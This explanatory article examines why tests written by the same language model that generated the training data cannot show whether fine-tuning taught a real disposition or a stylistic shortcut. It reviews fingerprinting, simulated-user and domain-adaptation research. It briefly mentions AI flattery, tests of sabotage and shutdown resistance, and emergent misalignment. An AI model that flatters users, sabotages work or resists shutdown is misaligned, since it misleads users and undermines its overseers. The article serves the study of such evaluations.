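# Generator Fingerprints Shared by Synthetic Training Data and Synthetic Tests

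## What does it mean for training data and a test to share an author?

Developers now train large language models partly on text that other language models wrote. For example, a developer who wants a more honest assistant can have an existing model write thousands of conversations in which an assistant behaves honestly, then train the new assistant to imitate them. The same existing model often writes the test too, which is another set of conversations that the developer uses to measure whether the training worked. The model that writes the conversations is called the generator, and a test written by the same generator as the training data is called a same-generator test.

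A generator's fingerprint is the set of habits in wording, format, structure and topic by which a reader or a program can recognise its text. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) calls these patterns "implicit fingerprints", and *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a classifier that identifies the source model with high accuracy. Training data and a test written by the same generator share this fingerprint. The situations in which people later use the assistant mostly lack it, so a high score on the test doesn't establish how the assistant will behave there.

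### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and dispositions

A language model acquires most of its general knowledge in pre-training, a long and expensive phase in which it processes billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and needs far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. It does this by minimising the sum of −log π(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) over every token (a word or part of one) in the answer, where π is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. The sum includes the tokens in the opening pleasantry and the bullet points.

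Writing good answers by hand is slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says this work is becoming less labour-intensive partly because of a shift towards synthetic data, which is artificially generated to mimic real-world data. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use.

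Fine-tuning can aim to teach a skill, such as reading radiological images, or a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike the training examples. The term comes from psychology, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. The paper also reports that asking a model about its dispositions is a poor way to learn them. Models often endorsed thinking before acting, then recommended impulsive actions to users who asked for advice.

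Language models do seem to have dispositions in this sense, though the prompt can outweigh them. *EigenBench* (2025), which scores models on how well their behaviour fits a set of values, combined five models with five persona instructions ("utilitarian", "corporate" and so on). The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for the other 21%. A developer who claims to have trained a disposition therefore needs to support the claim with a test that uses many different prompts.

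### Why developers generate their tests

Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 evaluation datasets for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023). According to Zhang and Pavlick's *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), they used these datasets to find cases of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Zhang and Pavlick also write that people use synthetic training data to save time and labour, and they list reducing sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) among its uses.

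Researchers also generate tests to save time. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a tool from Anthropic that turns a written description of a behaviour into a set of test scenarios. They argue that hand-made tests of behaviour take a lot of researchers' time, exist only in small numbers, and lose their value once they leak into training data or models outgrow them. They used the tool to produce tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models. The test sets took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate.

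Two of those behaviours were sabotage and resistance to being shut down. Ordinary chat logs contain few occasions for either, so a developer has to invent them. Generating the scenarios also lets the developer fix the topic, the length of the conversation and the pressure on the model, then make a hundred variations. This control has limits, and Gupta and colleagues advise against using their tool where exactly one word must change between two test cases. The method is also used outside the companies. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool that audits models in generated scenarios, mentions recent work with the tool by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

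These are good reasons to generate a test, but not to use the same generator that produced the training data. People reuse that generator mostly because it is already set up and randomly splitting its output takes no extra work.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that doesn't flatter. The developer describes this behaviour to a generator and asks for 10,000 short conversations in which a user presents some work or a plan, hoping for praise, and the assistant assesses it honestly. The developer shuffles the conversations, trains on 9,500 and holds out 500 as the test. The fine-tuned model sees only the user's side of those 500 and writes its own replies. Another language model, the judge, then marks each reply as flattering or honest. Say the share of flattering replies falls from 60% before training to 4% afterwards.

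A generator might habitually write users who use full sentences, mention their profession, say how many months they have spent on a novel or business plan, and end by asking what the assistant thinks. Its assistants might begin with one real merit, say "that said", and list three weaknesses. A real user might instead paste in half a cover letter with the single word "thoughts?", or, forty messages into a conversation, mention in passing a plan to quit a job while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

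The fall from 60% to 4% is consistent with two explanations. The model may have become less inclined to flatter anyone. Or it may have learned only to answer messages like the generator's with replies like the generator's, in which case it still flatters the owner of the cover letter as much as before.

A narrower rule like this, which gives the right behaviour on the training and test data by relying on an incidental feature, is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made the term standard and collected cases from across the field. One image classifier recognised cows well only when they stood on grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with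 how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Testing it on more scans from the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem. In the invented example, the model may rely on the generator's style as this classifier relied on the metal token, and testing on the 500 held-out conversations cannot show whether it does.

### Removing duplicates does not remove the author

A careful developer will object that the training and test sets have been through a duplicate filter. Such filters address contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions in training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two of Nvidia's models, describes a recent example. The pipeline compared every training sample with every question in 30 benchmarks. It counted the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) from the question that reappeared in the sample. It also measured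 the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A judge then decided which samples to remove. The pipeline deleted 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

If the developer applies a filter like this to the 10,000 conversations and it finds two novelists with nearly the same plot, the developer deletes one and the generator writes a replacement. At the end, sim(x, t) ≤ τ for every training conversation x and every test conversation t, where sim is the similarity score and τ is the highest value the developer allows. This condition constrains pairs of texts, but the fingerprint is a property of the whole collection. Both sets are still samples from the distribution of texts this generator tends to write, with the closest pairs removed, and the condition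 doesn't limit how far that distribution is from the messages of real users. For example, messages from a novelist and a restaurant owner can have almost no nouns in common and still both state the person's profession, count their months of effort and ask what the assistant thinks.

Human review has the same limitation. Taubenfeld and colleagues had three people check each of 2,480 generated scenarios and kept the 2,262 that all three approved. This is worth doing because it removes incoherent scenarios and false dilemmas, but the remaining scenarios still have the same author.

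In practice, filters do not even catch everything they are meant to catch. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as a benchmark question but different wording. They then ran published filters over the matches. The best single method removed 6.5% of the matches for one programming benchmark and under 1% for another.

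In their fine-tuning experiments, they trained the model on copies or rewordings of half of a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had not seen. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this comparison is weak because the model scored near chance there. Training on texts that were merely close to the MuSR questions in embedding barely changed the score. So questions from one benchmark share something beyond similar topics that a model can learn from half of them. The experiment was not designed to show whether this is the type of puzzle, the format or the habits of whoever wrote the questions.

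### A real case

The invented split of 9,500 and 500 has a close counterpart in published work. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied two ways bad behaviour spreads between settings. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model misbehave in unrelated contexts. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a teacher model's misbehaviour from training data that look harmless. They constructed their data in the same way as the invented developer, though they aimed to measure a bad disposition and the developer wants a good one.

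The researchers crossed three subjects (medicine, finance, sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique, summarising) to get 12 conditions. For each condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote user messages and answers together, ten pairs per call, with three sample pairs to imitate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model of the same family, then scored the candidates, and the researchers kept those whose harmful answer was clearly harmful and still coherent. To remove near-paraphrases, they dropped any candidate with an embedding similarity above 0.92 to one already kept. They then drew 4,500 of the remaining examples per condition and split them at random into 4,100 for training and 400 for evaluation.

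The split guards against memorisation of particular questions, but neither it nor the grid controls for shared authorship. When a model trained on harmful medical advice gives harmful answers about finance, the subject has changed, but the writer of the prompts, the sample-and-imitate procedure and the selecting model are the same.

Askin and colleagues also ran a second test, for which Claude Opus 4.7, from a different company, wrote 240 prompts on 29 subjects for the same four tasks. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to these prompts too, which is fair evidence that the effect does not depend on prompts in Gemini's style. The second test cannot show how much that style contributed, because it also differed from the first in its range of subjects and its scoring instructions. Since its prompts were still written by a language model, the results provide little evidence about natural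 prompts, the ones that arise in real use.

### Three places where the generator can leave its mark

In a design like this, the fingerprint can enter through the prompts, the answers the model trains on, and the judge's scoring.

The generator's influence is most visible in the prompts, because it writes the user messages in both the training data and the test. Their content depends on which model writes them. Gupta and colleagues had a model write 100 test questions on political topics, then repeated the task with other models. GPT-5 produced largely neutral questions, while Grok 4 produced more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried.

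The training answers work differently, because the test doesn't contain the generator's answers. Instead, the fine-tuned model learns from them to write somewhat like the generator. In the invented example, the model may learn to include the merit, the "that said" and the three weaknesses, whether or not it also learns to be honest.

The remaining route is scoring, where a judge that is the generator, or a related model, may reward the style that the trained model has inherited. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage, in a paper of that name. They gave the same 30,000 prompts to three generators and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, so the copies differed only in which generator's answers they had learned from. Judges tended to favour the copy trained on their own answers. The effect was strong in two of the three pairs of generators and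 close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Preference leakage is related to self-bias, the advantage that a model has on a test it wrote or scored itself.

Developers can limit the judge's influence without changing the rest of the design. Taubenfeld and colleagues had their judge decide only which of two pre-written actions a reply recommended, which left little room for stylistic preferences to affect the verdict. Askin and colleagues used the same Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge that had helped select the training data. They compared its verdicts with a person's on 400 answers and found agreement of between 88% and 96%, depending on the task. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rescore a sample, and the two models' alignment scores correlated at 0.87. These checks test whether the judge read the answers correctly, but not whether the model would have answered differently if someone else had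 written the question, so what follows focuses more on the prompts and the training answers than on the judge.

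## How reliably can a text be traced to the language model that wrote it?

Researchers measure a fingerprint by training a source classifier, a model that predicts which generator wrote a text, or whether a human did. If two generators wrote identically, no classifier could tell their texts apart better than by guessing, so accuracy above the guessing rate shows how much their texts differ.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun, Yida Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models from 2024 had written an answer (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3). They gave all five the same prompts and collected 11,000 answers from each, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier was an existing embedding model with an extra layer that picks one of the five names. It picked the right one for 97.1% of the test answers,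 compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Since the prompts were the same, the classifier could not succeed just by learning that one model had received more questions about a topic such as cooking.

Four smaller open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, were almost as easy to tell apart, with 96.3% accuracy against 25% by chance. Accuracy was 87.3% for the base versions of these models, which have only had pre-training. Fine-tuning may therefore make models easier to tell apart, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the base models were continuing web pages instead of answering questions.

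Models from one family are harder to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the classifier reached 59.8% accuracy, where chance is 25%. It barely distinguished the 14-billion from the 32-billion version (63.1%, where chance is 50%). A developer who trains on text from one size and tests with text from another is therefore using generators that write more alike than a reader might assume from their names.

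A classifier might also learn the quirks of one set of prompts. To check for this, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the small models' answers to one of four prompt sets and tested it on their answers to the other three. Accuracy never fell below 88.3%. The fingerprint was detectable whether a model or a person wrote the prompt. A classifier trained on answers to UltraChat, a mostly synthetic dialogue dataset, reached 92.4% on answers to WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots.

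Simple instructions to the generator don't remove the fingerprint either. Accuracy in identifying the source model fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the researchers asked the small models for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Accuracy was about 50% using only the first token of an answer. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, probably does little to hide the fingerprint. A classifier had trouble telling apart texts that one Llama model had written at five different temperatures (37.9% accuracy against 20% by chance), so the setting seems to change the style only slightly.

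### Which features identify the model

To find out what the classifier relies on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts so that only some of their features remained, then trained a new classifier on the altered texts. These are the results for the five chat models, where guessing gives 20%:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
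| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Frequencies of single words and two-word phrases | 85.5% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase of the answer | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Vocabulary alone is nearly enough to identify the model. Accuracy is still 88.9% after the words are shuffled, which destroys the grammar, the argument and the order of the points. The classifier that received only word and phrase frequencies was linear, so the researchers could see which phrases it weighted most. For GPT-4o these included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and for Claude "according to", "based on" and "here". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four models. None of these words is specific to a topic. Accuracy drops to 39.1% when the letters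 are shuffled, because this destroys the words and all five models use each letter at almost the same rate.

Such ordinary words identify a model so well because small differences in how often each model uses them add up over a text. Suppose that generator 1 uses the word w with probability p₁(w) and generator 2 uses it with probability p₂(w). If we treat the words as independent, which is a simplification, the evidence that generator 1 wrote a text is the sum of log(p₁(w)/p₂(w)) over all its words. If a word contributes 0.02 on average (an invented figure), ten words give 0.2, or odds of about 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Three hundred words give 6, or odds of about 400 to 1. This pattern agrees with the experiment, in which accuracy rose with the length of the text and levelled off at around 256 tokens.

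Formatting alone can help identify the model. The researchers replaced all text with "xxx" and kept only the bold and italic type, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks. The classifier still picked the right model out of five with 73.1% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote many answers with no headers or bold type, while the other four models used them more.

The researchers used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase, translate and summarise every answer. Accuracy was 91.8% on the Chinese translations, which contain none of the original English words, so vocabulary isn't necessary to identify the model, even though it is nearly sufficient. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in meaning. But a faithful paraphrase or translation also keeps the number of points, their order and the space given to each, so the result may reflect organisation more than content.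 A one-paragraph summary removes most of that organisation, and accuracy falls to 58.1%. That is still almost three times the guessing rate, so the models do seem to differ somewhat in content.

The signals are redundant, so a developer who strips the markdown or has another model reword the data removes some of them but leaves enough to identify the source. In the invented example of the assistant that shouldn't flatter, rewording could remove every "that said" from the answers and still leave the pattern of one merit followed by three weaknesses.

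### Newer models and longer lists

These results come from 2024 models and from closed lists, where the classifier only has to choose among a few known models. Accuracy depends a good deal on which models are on the list. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, collected about three million texts from twelve older models and from human writers. Their best classifier was right 71% of the time, against about 8% by chance, and mostly confused closely related models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It was based on BERT, an older language model, but this probably explains only part of the lower accuracy, since BERT reached 91.1% on the five chat models tested by Sun and colleagues. The longer list, which includes several models from the same companies, is a more likely cause.

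A classifier also becomes less accurate when models are updated. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on four versions each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). They trained it on news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews from the oldest version in each family. Random guessing would identify the correct family 20% of the time. The classifier was right for 99.6% of new texts of the same kinds, and for 95.0% of patents and Stack Exchange posts, which were not in its training data. Its accuracy fell to 72.0% on the same kinds of text from the three later versions of each family, and to 65.3% when both the kind of text and the version changed.

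Ko and colleagues then built a more robust method called ATLAS. It adapts a separate copy of one language model to each family's texts. Given a new text, it computes how probable each token is under each copy and attributes the text to the family whose copy predicts it best overall. It also caps the influence of any single token, so that one unusual word can't determine the result. ATLAS reached 84.3% on later versions and 74.3% when the kind of text changed too. A family's fingerprint therefore partly persists from one release to the next. If a developer generates training data with one version and the test with its successor, the overlap between their fingerprints shrinks but doesn't disappear.

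In the most demanding experiment, reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 current models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed each text to a frontier model and asked who had written it, without giving it any candidates, examples or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and for 35.1% of those from the other eight companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did about as well on texts from those three companies, but GPT-6.1 Sol was right for only 58.8% of them and almost none of the others.

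Naming the exact model was much harder. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 10.7% of all texts, and for one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. These errors may only reflect what was in its training data, because it was right far more often (64%) on texts from the three models that had been public longest. A classifier trained on examples from the new models might well tell them apart, so the result doesn't show that a company's recent models all write alike.

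Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each misattributed at least 89% of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had recognised Moonshot as the source of 93% of the texts from an earlier release, Kimi K2.5, so it did not attribute everything by Moonshot to Claude. Desai and colleagues point out that Anthropic has accused both companies of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, and a model trained in this way can take on the other model's style. When Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six models whose teachers were known, it attributed most of each model's texts to the teacher's family. A developer who switches to another company's generator for the test may therefore still get much of the first generator's fingerprint.

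A closed list of candidates can skew such a finding. ATLAS, which could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, attributed 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude. Fable 5.2, which could name any developer, correctly named Moonshot for 77%. The two studies used different texts, but K2.6 evidently had its own style as well as a resemblance to Claude, and ATLAS's three options could capture only the resemblance.

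Human writers also have fingerprints. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer behind 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a machine learning conference, though neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. A test written by one person would therefore also have a recognisable author, but that person would not have written the training data as well.

### Favourite subjects, names and endings

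In most of these experiments every model received the same prompts, which keeps the subject constant and isolates the style. A generator that writes training conversations often has to invent the subject as well, and it produces some subjects more often than others.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models in four families. Each text continued one of 36 openings that mention no subject, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open family, wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most frequent subject was literature (9.1%), followed by psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect this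 reflects exam data in its training.

The families also wrote about the same subject at different levels of difficulty. A judge rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, against 27.6% of Llama's. Qwen got stuck repeating a phrase in 10.3% of its texts and DeepSeek in 1.9%. When GPT-OSS got stuck, it tended to repeat formatting marks, while Qwen tended to repeat polite closing remarks.

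Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's. With the template, the models often answered a vague opening by asking what the user wanted. A developer's generator runs with a template and detailed instructions, so these percentages don't predict the subjects of its conversations. They are better read as defaults, which may appear wherever the instructions leave a choice open. If the instructions specify only that "a user presents some work", one generator might produce mostly programmers and another mostly novelists. Gupta and colleagues compared political test questions and found that the slant varied with the model that wrote them. Their comparison is closer to a developer's situation and is consistent with this reading.

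There is also evidence of smaller recurring choices. Desai and colleagues required each frontier model to explain its attributions with quotations, then pooled the explanations into a profile of each company's style. They kept only features that a frontier model cited for at least a quarter of a company's texts of one kind and clearly more often than for any other company's. According to these profiles, Gemini gives invented people the same few common names and makes up sources and quotations in news articles. Claude's stories return to a motif, refer back to their opening and end quietly. GPT's stories have clipped dialogue and aphorisms, and in news articles GPT notes gaps in the evidence instead of filling them. The profiles also include punctuation habits. GPT uses curly quotation marks and omits the comma before "and" in a list, Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude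 puts spaces around its dashes.

These profiles are language models' descriptions, not counts, and a model's explanation may not match what led it to its answer. However, the three models that could identify the big companies largely agreed on the profiles. If the profiles are right, a test written by the same model as the training data could repeat names, plot shapes and closing lines from that data, even after duplicate filtering.

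### Different models also resemble one another

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt that each model's habits are entirely its own, so changing the generator may not be a complete remedy. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, on a scale where 1 means practically identical.

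The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a phone case using the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching", and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, while a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

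Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to the comparison Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request will share a subject, length and format even if their ideas have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

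The objection weakens the finding but doesn't remove it. The original answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell how much of the remaining similarity is peculiar to language models. The new study also found that metaphors for time were even more concentrated than the original description implies. Of 750 answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% compared time to a river. In the original researchers' data, 90.2% did, and only 3.3% used weaving. But time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

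A classifier can tell models apart 97% of the time even though they resemble each other this much, because it needs only some feature that differs consistently, however small. A similarity score reflects the whole text, and two answers to the same question share most of their content. For example, fifteen models can all compare time to a river but each introduce the comparison in its own way. A developer who uses a second model to generate a test therefore removes the first model's particular habits, but the test may keep the situations, arguments and images that both models tend to choose.

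### What AI-written text has in common

Detectors of AI text provide another way to look for features that generators share. A detector is a source classifier with only two labels, human and AI. If a detector trained on text from some generators can also identify text from others, the generators' text must have something in common that human writing lacks.

In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) collected English and Russian texts from 38 generators and matched each with a human text on the same theme. They removed markdown and stock refusals so that a detector could not rely on them. They then trained a detector without any text from one model family and tested it on that family. Their measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of AI texts the detector catches with the share of texts it flags that are AI-written. Leaving out the family lowered F1 from 0.839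 to 0.828 for DeepSeek and from 0.811 to 0.809 for Mistral, but raised it from 0.872 to 0.877 for Llama.

Drops of under 1.5 points suggest that the detector had learned features of AI text in general, but the evidence is limited. The researchers left out only three of the model families in their collection. The text representing DeepSeek came from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its own model's outputs, and Qwen's family stayed in the training data when DeepSeek's was left out. In the related task of finding AI-written passages within a mixed text, their detectors did worse on the output of GPT-2 and CTRL, two much older models absent from the training data.

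Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, got less encouraging results. They trained each detector on one generator, one way of prompting it and one kind of text, after removing giveaways such as "Certainly!" and bullet points. The detectors were almost perfect on new texts of the same sort, but those trained on Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama. When the generator stayed the same but the prompt included three human-written examples to imitate, accuracy was 80% to 89%. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts did worst on news articles, with accuracy as low as 57% (random guessing would give 50%).

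The two studies trained their detectors on different data, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A detector trained on dozens of generators does best by relying on features that most of them share. A detector trained on one generator and one kind of text can rely on any feature that separates that generator from the human writers, even one that is useless elsewhere. Xia and colleagues found that accuracy on new generators was related to differences in the use of past tenses and of the pronoun "it", and that two types of detector trained on the same data relied on different features. A model fine-tuned on one generator's conversations learns a different task, but its training data is as narrow as that of these detectors.

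Current frontier models detect AI text without special training. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents from 24 benchmarks and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents. Because the benchmarks cover many generators, this is good evidence that AI-written text in general still has recognisable features in late 2026, beyond any that distinguish one model from another.

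### When the model writes the user's messages

The experiments so far cover answers, stories and articles, but a same-generator test shares only the user's side of the conversation with the training data. The relevant evidence comes from research on simulated users, which are language models that play a person talking to an assistant.

Simulated users are easy to tell from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports results for 20 models playing the role of user. Using embeddings that represent the user's behaviour, a simple linear classifier separated the models from real users with 94.7% to 99.3% accuracy in conversations about coding and 96.8% to 99.6% in conversations about writing. GPT-5.4 was the hardest to detect in both. Larger models were not reliably harder to detect, as the Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion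 parameters was easier to detect than the one with 9 billion.

The gap between real and model-written user messages remains even when the model has a real message to work from. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) paired 998 real messages from WildChat with a language model's reconstructions of them. A judge rated how much each one resembled a user's message, and the real messages averaged 4.07 while the reconstructions averaged 2.94. The largest difference was in pacing, meaning how the user spreads information over the conversation.

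Other studies describe the same difference in more detail. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators recorded why simulated customers in customer-service conversations seemed non-human. The most common fault was a lack of human imperfections such as typos, fillers and unfinished sentences, at rates of 93.8% to 98.8% for Gemini and Doubao models. The next was overly neat structure, at 41.2% to 50.6%. Real customers wrote tersely and revealed their problem gradually, while simulated ones often said everything at once and cooperated too readily. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) finds similar differences using a classifier with 19 measures of behaviour, including how often a user abruptly drops one approach and tries another. The most informative measures were the share of very short messages and how much message length varied.

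These researchers measured differences close to those in the invented example, where the novelist explains everything in full sentences and the real user types "thoughts?" Many of the differences are in how the conversation unfolds, so adding typos to the generator's messages would not be enough to hide them.

There is less evidence on whether one can tell which model wrote a user's messages than on whether a model or a human wrote them. The closest study, *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), trained simulated users on different collections of real conversations, gave them the same goals and had them all talk to the same assistant. A classifier could tell which of two simulated users had taken part in a conversation with 62.9% to 91.5% accuracy, depending on the pair, where chance is 50%. Another classifier, trained only on the real conversations, reached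 59.3% to 75.1%, so the simulated users had picked up recognisable habits from the people they imitated.

These figures are mostly lower than those for answers, but the test was also stricter because the simulated users in the published comparison were all built on Llama models and were assigned their topics. Two generators from different companies that each invent the user, the problem and the wording would probably be easier to tell apart. This is an inference from the results on answers and subjects, and it still needs testing on the conversations developers generate to teach or measure honesty.

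## Why can a test from the same generator not tell a disposition from a shortcut?

A model that is honest with everyone and a model that is honest only when a message reads like the generator's do equally well on a same-generator test. To put this formally, let p₁ be the rate of the desired behaviour on prompts that carry the fingerprint, p₀ the rate on prompts that lack it, and q the share of real prompts that carry it. The test estimates p₁. The rate in actual use is

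r = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀

In the invented example, honest replies on the test rose from 40% to 96%, so p₁ = 0.96. Suppose that 2% of real prompts read like the generator's, and that the model learned only the shortcut. It is then as flattering as before on all other prompts, so p₀ = 0.40 and r = 0.02 × 0.96 + 0.98 × 0.40 ≈ 41%. Training has raised honesty by 56 percentage points on the test and by about one point in use.

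The developer knows p₁ and may be able to estimate q, but these two numbers barely constrain r. With p₁ = 0.96 and q = 0.02, r can range from 2%, if the model always flatters on prompts without the fingerprint, to 99.9%, if it never does.

A larger test from the same generator doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of p₁ more precise. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n items is 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n), which gives ±1.7 points for 500 items and ±0.17 points for 50,000. The gap between p₁ and r is (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀), or 55 points here, and does not depend on n. Testing on just 100 natural prompts would be more useful, because it would estimate p₀ to within about 10 points and narrow the possible range of r from 98 points to about 19.

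The formula treats the fingerprint as either present or absent, but a message can resemble the generator's to any degree. A fuller version would average the model's behaviour over all real prompts, while the test would still average it over the generator's prompts. The value of q depends on where the assistant works. If 90% of the messages it receives came from software agents built on the generator, r would be 90% even for a model that had learned only the shortcut. A small q is more realistic for an assistant that people type to, because classifiers separate simulated users from real ones with about 95% accuracy or better.

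### What learning theory guarantees

One might hope for a theorem that limits how far r can fall below p₁. The field to look in is domain adaptation, which studies models that learn from one kind of data (the source domain) and then work on another (the target domain). *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) counts the results of Shai Ben-David's group among the cornerstones of the field. The best known is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers with two possible answers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

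ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is any rule that the classifier could learn, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in the source and target domains. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one such rule achieves. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of cases in each domain. The distance d is twice the largest difference between the source and target fractions, over all pairs of rules, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

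The bound follows from comparing h with the best joint rule, h*. If both make few errors in the source domain, they must mostly agree there. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement in the target domain can be higher by at most ½d. Since h* also makes few errors in the target domain, h's error rate there can't be much higher than its rate of disagreement with h*.

In the invented example, the source domain is the generator's conversations and the target domain is real ones. The rule "be honest with everyone" does well in both, so λ is close to zero. But d is large, because this rule and the shortcut never disagree on the generator's prompts but often disagree on real ones.

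Nobody can compare every pair of rules, so researchers estimate the distance with a source classifier, a method from an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. They train the classifier on equal numbers of texts from the two domains to predict which domain each text came from, then compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 if it makes no errors.

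At 99% accuracy, the distance is 2(1 − 0.02) = 1.96. Adding half of that, 0.98, to the 4% test error gives an upper limit of 102% on the error in real use, which rules out no error rate. Even if the model had made no errors on the test, it could still flatter in 98% of real conversations without exceeding the limit.

This 98% matches the worst case from the formula. If all of the generator's prompts and 2% of real prompts carry the fingerprint, a classifier that looks only for the fingerprint mislabels 2% of the real prompts and none of the generator's, so its overall accuracy is 99%. In general, half the distance measured with this classifier is 1 − q, the same factor that multiplies p₀ in the formula.

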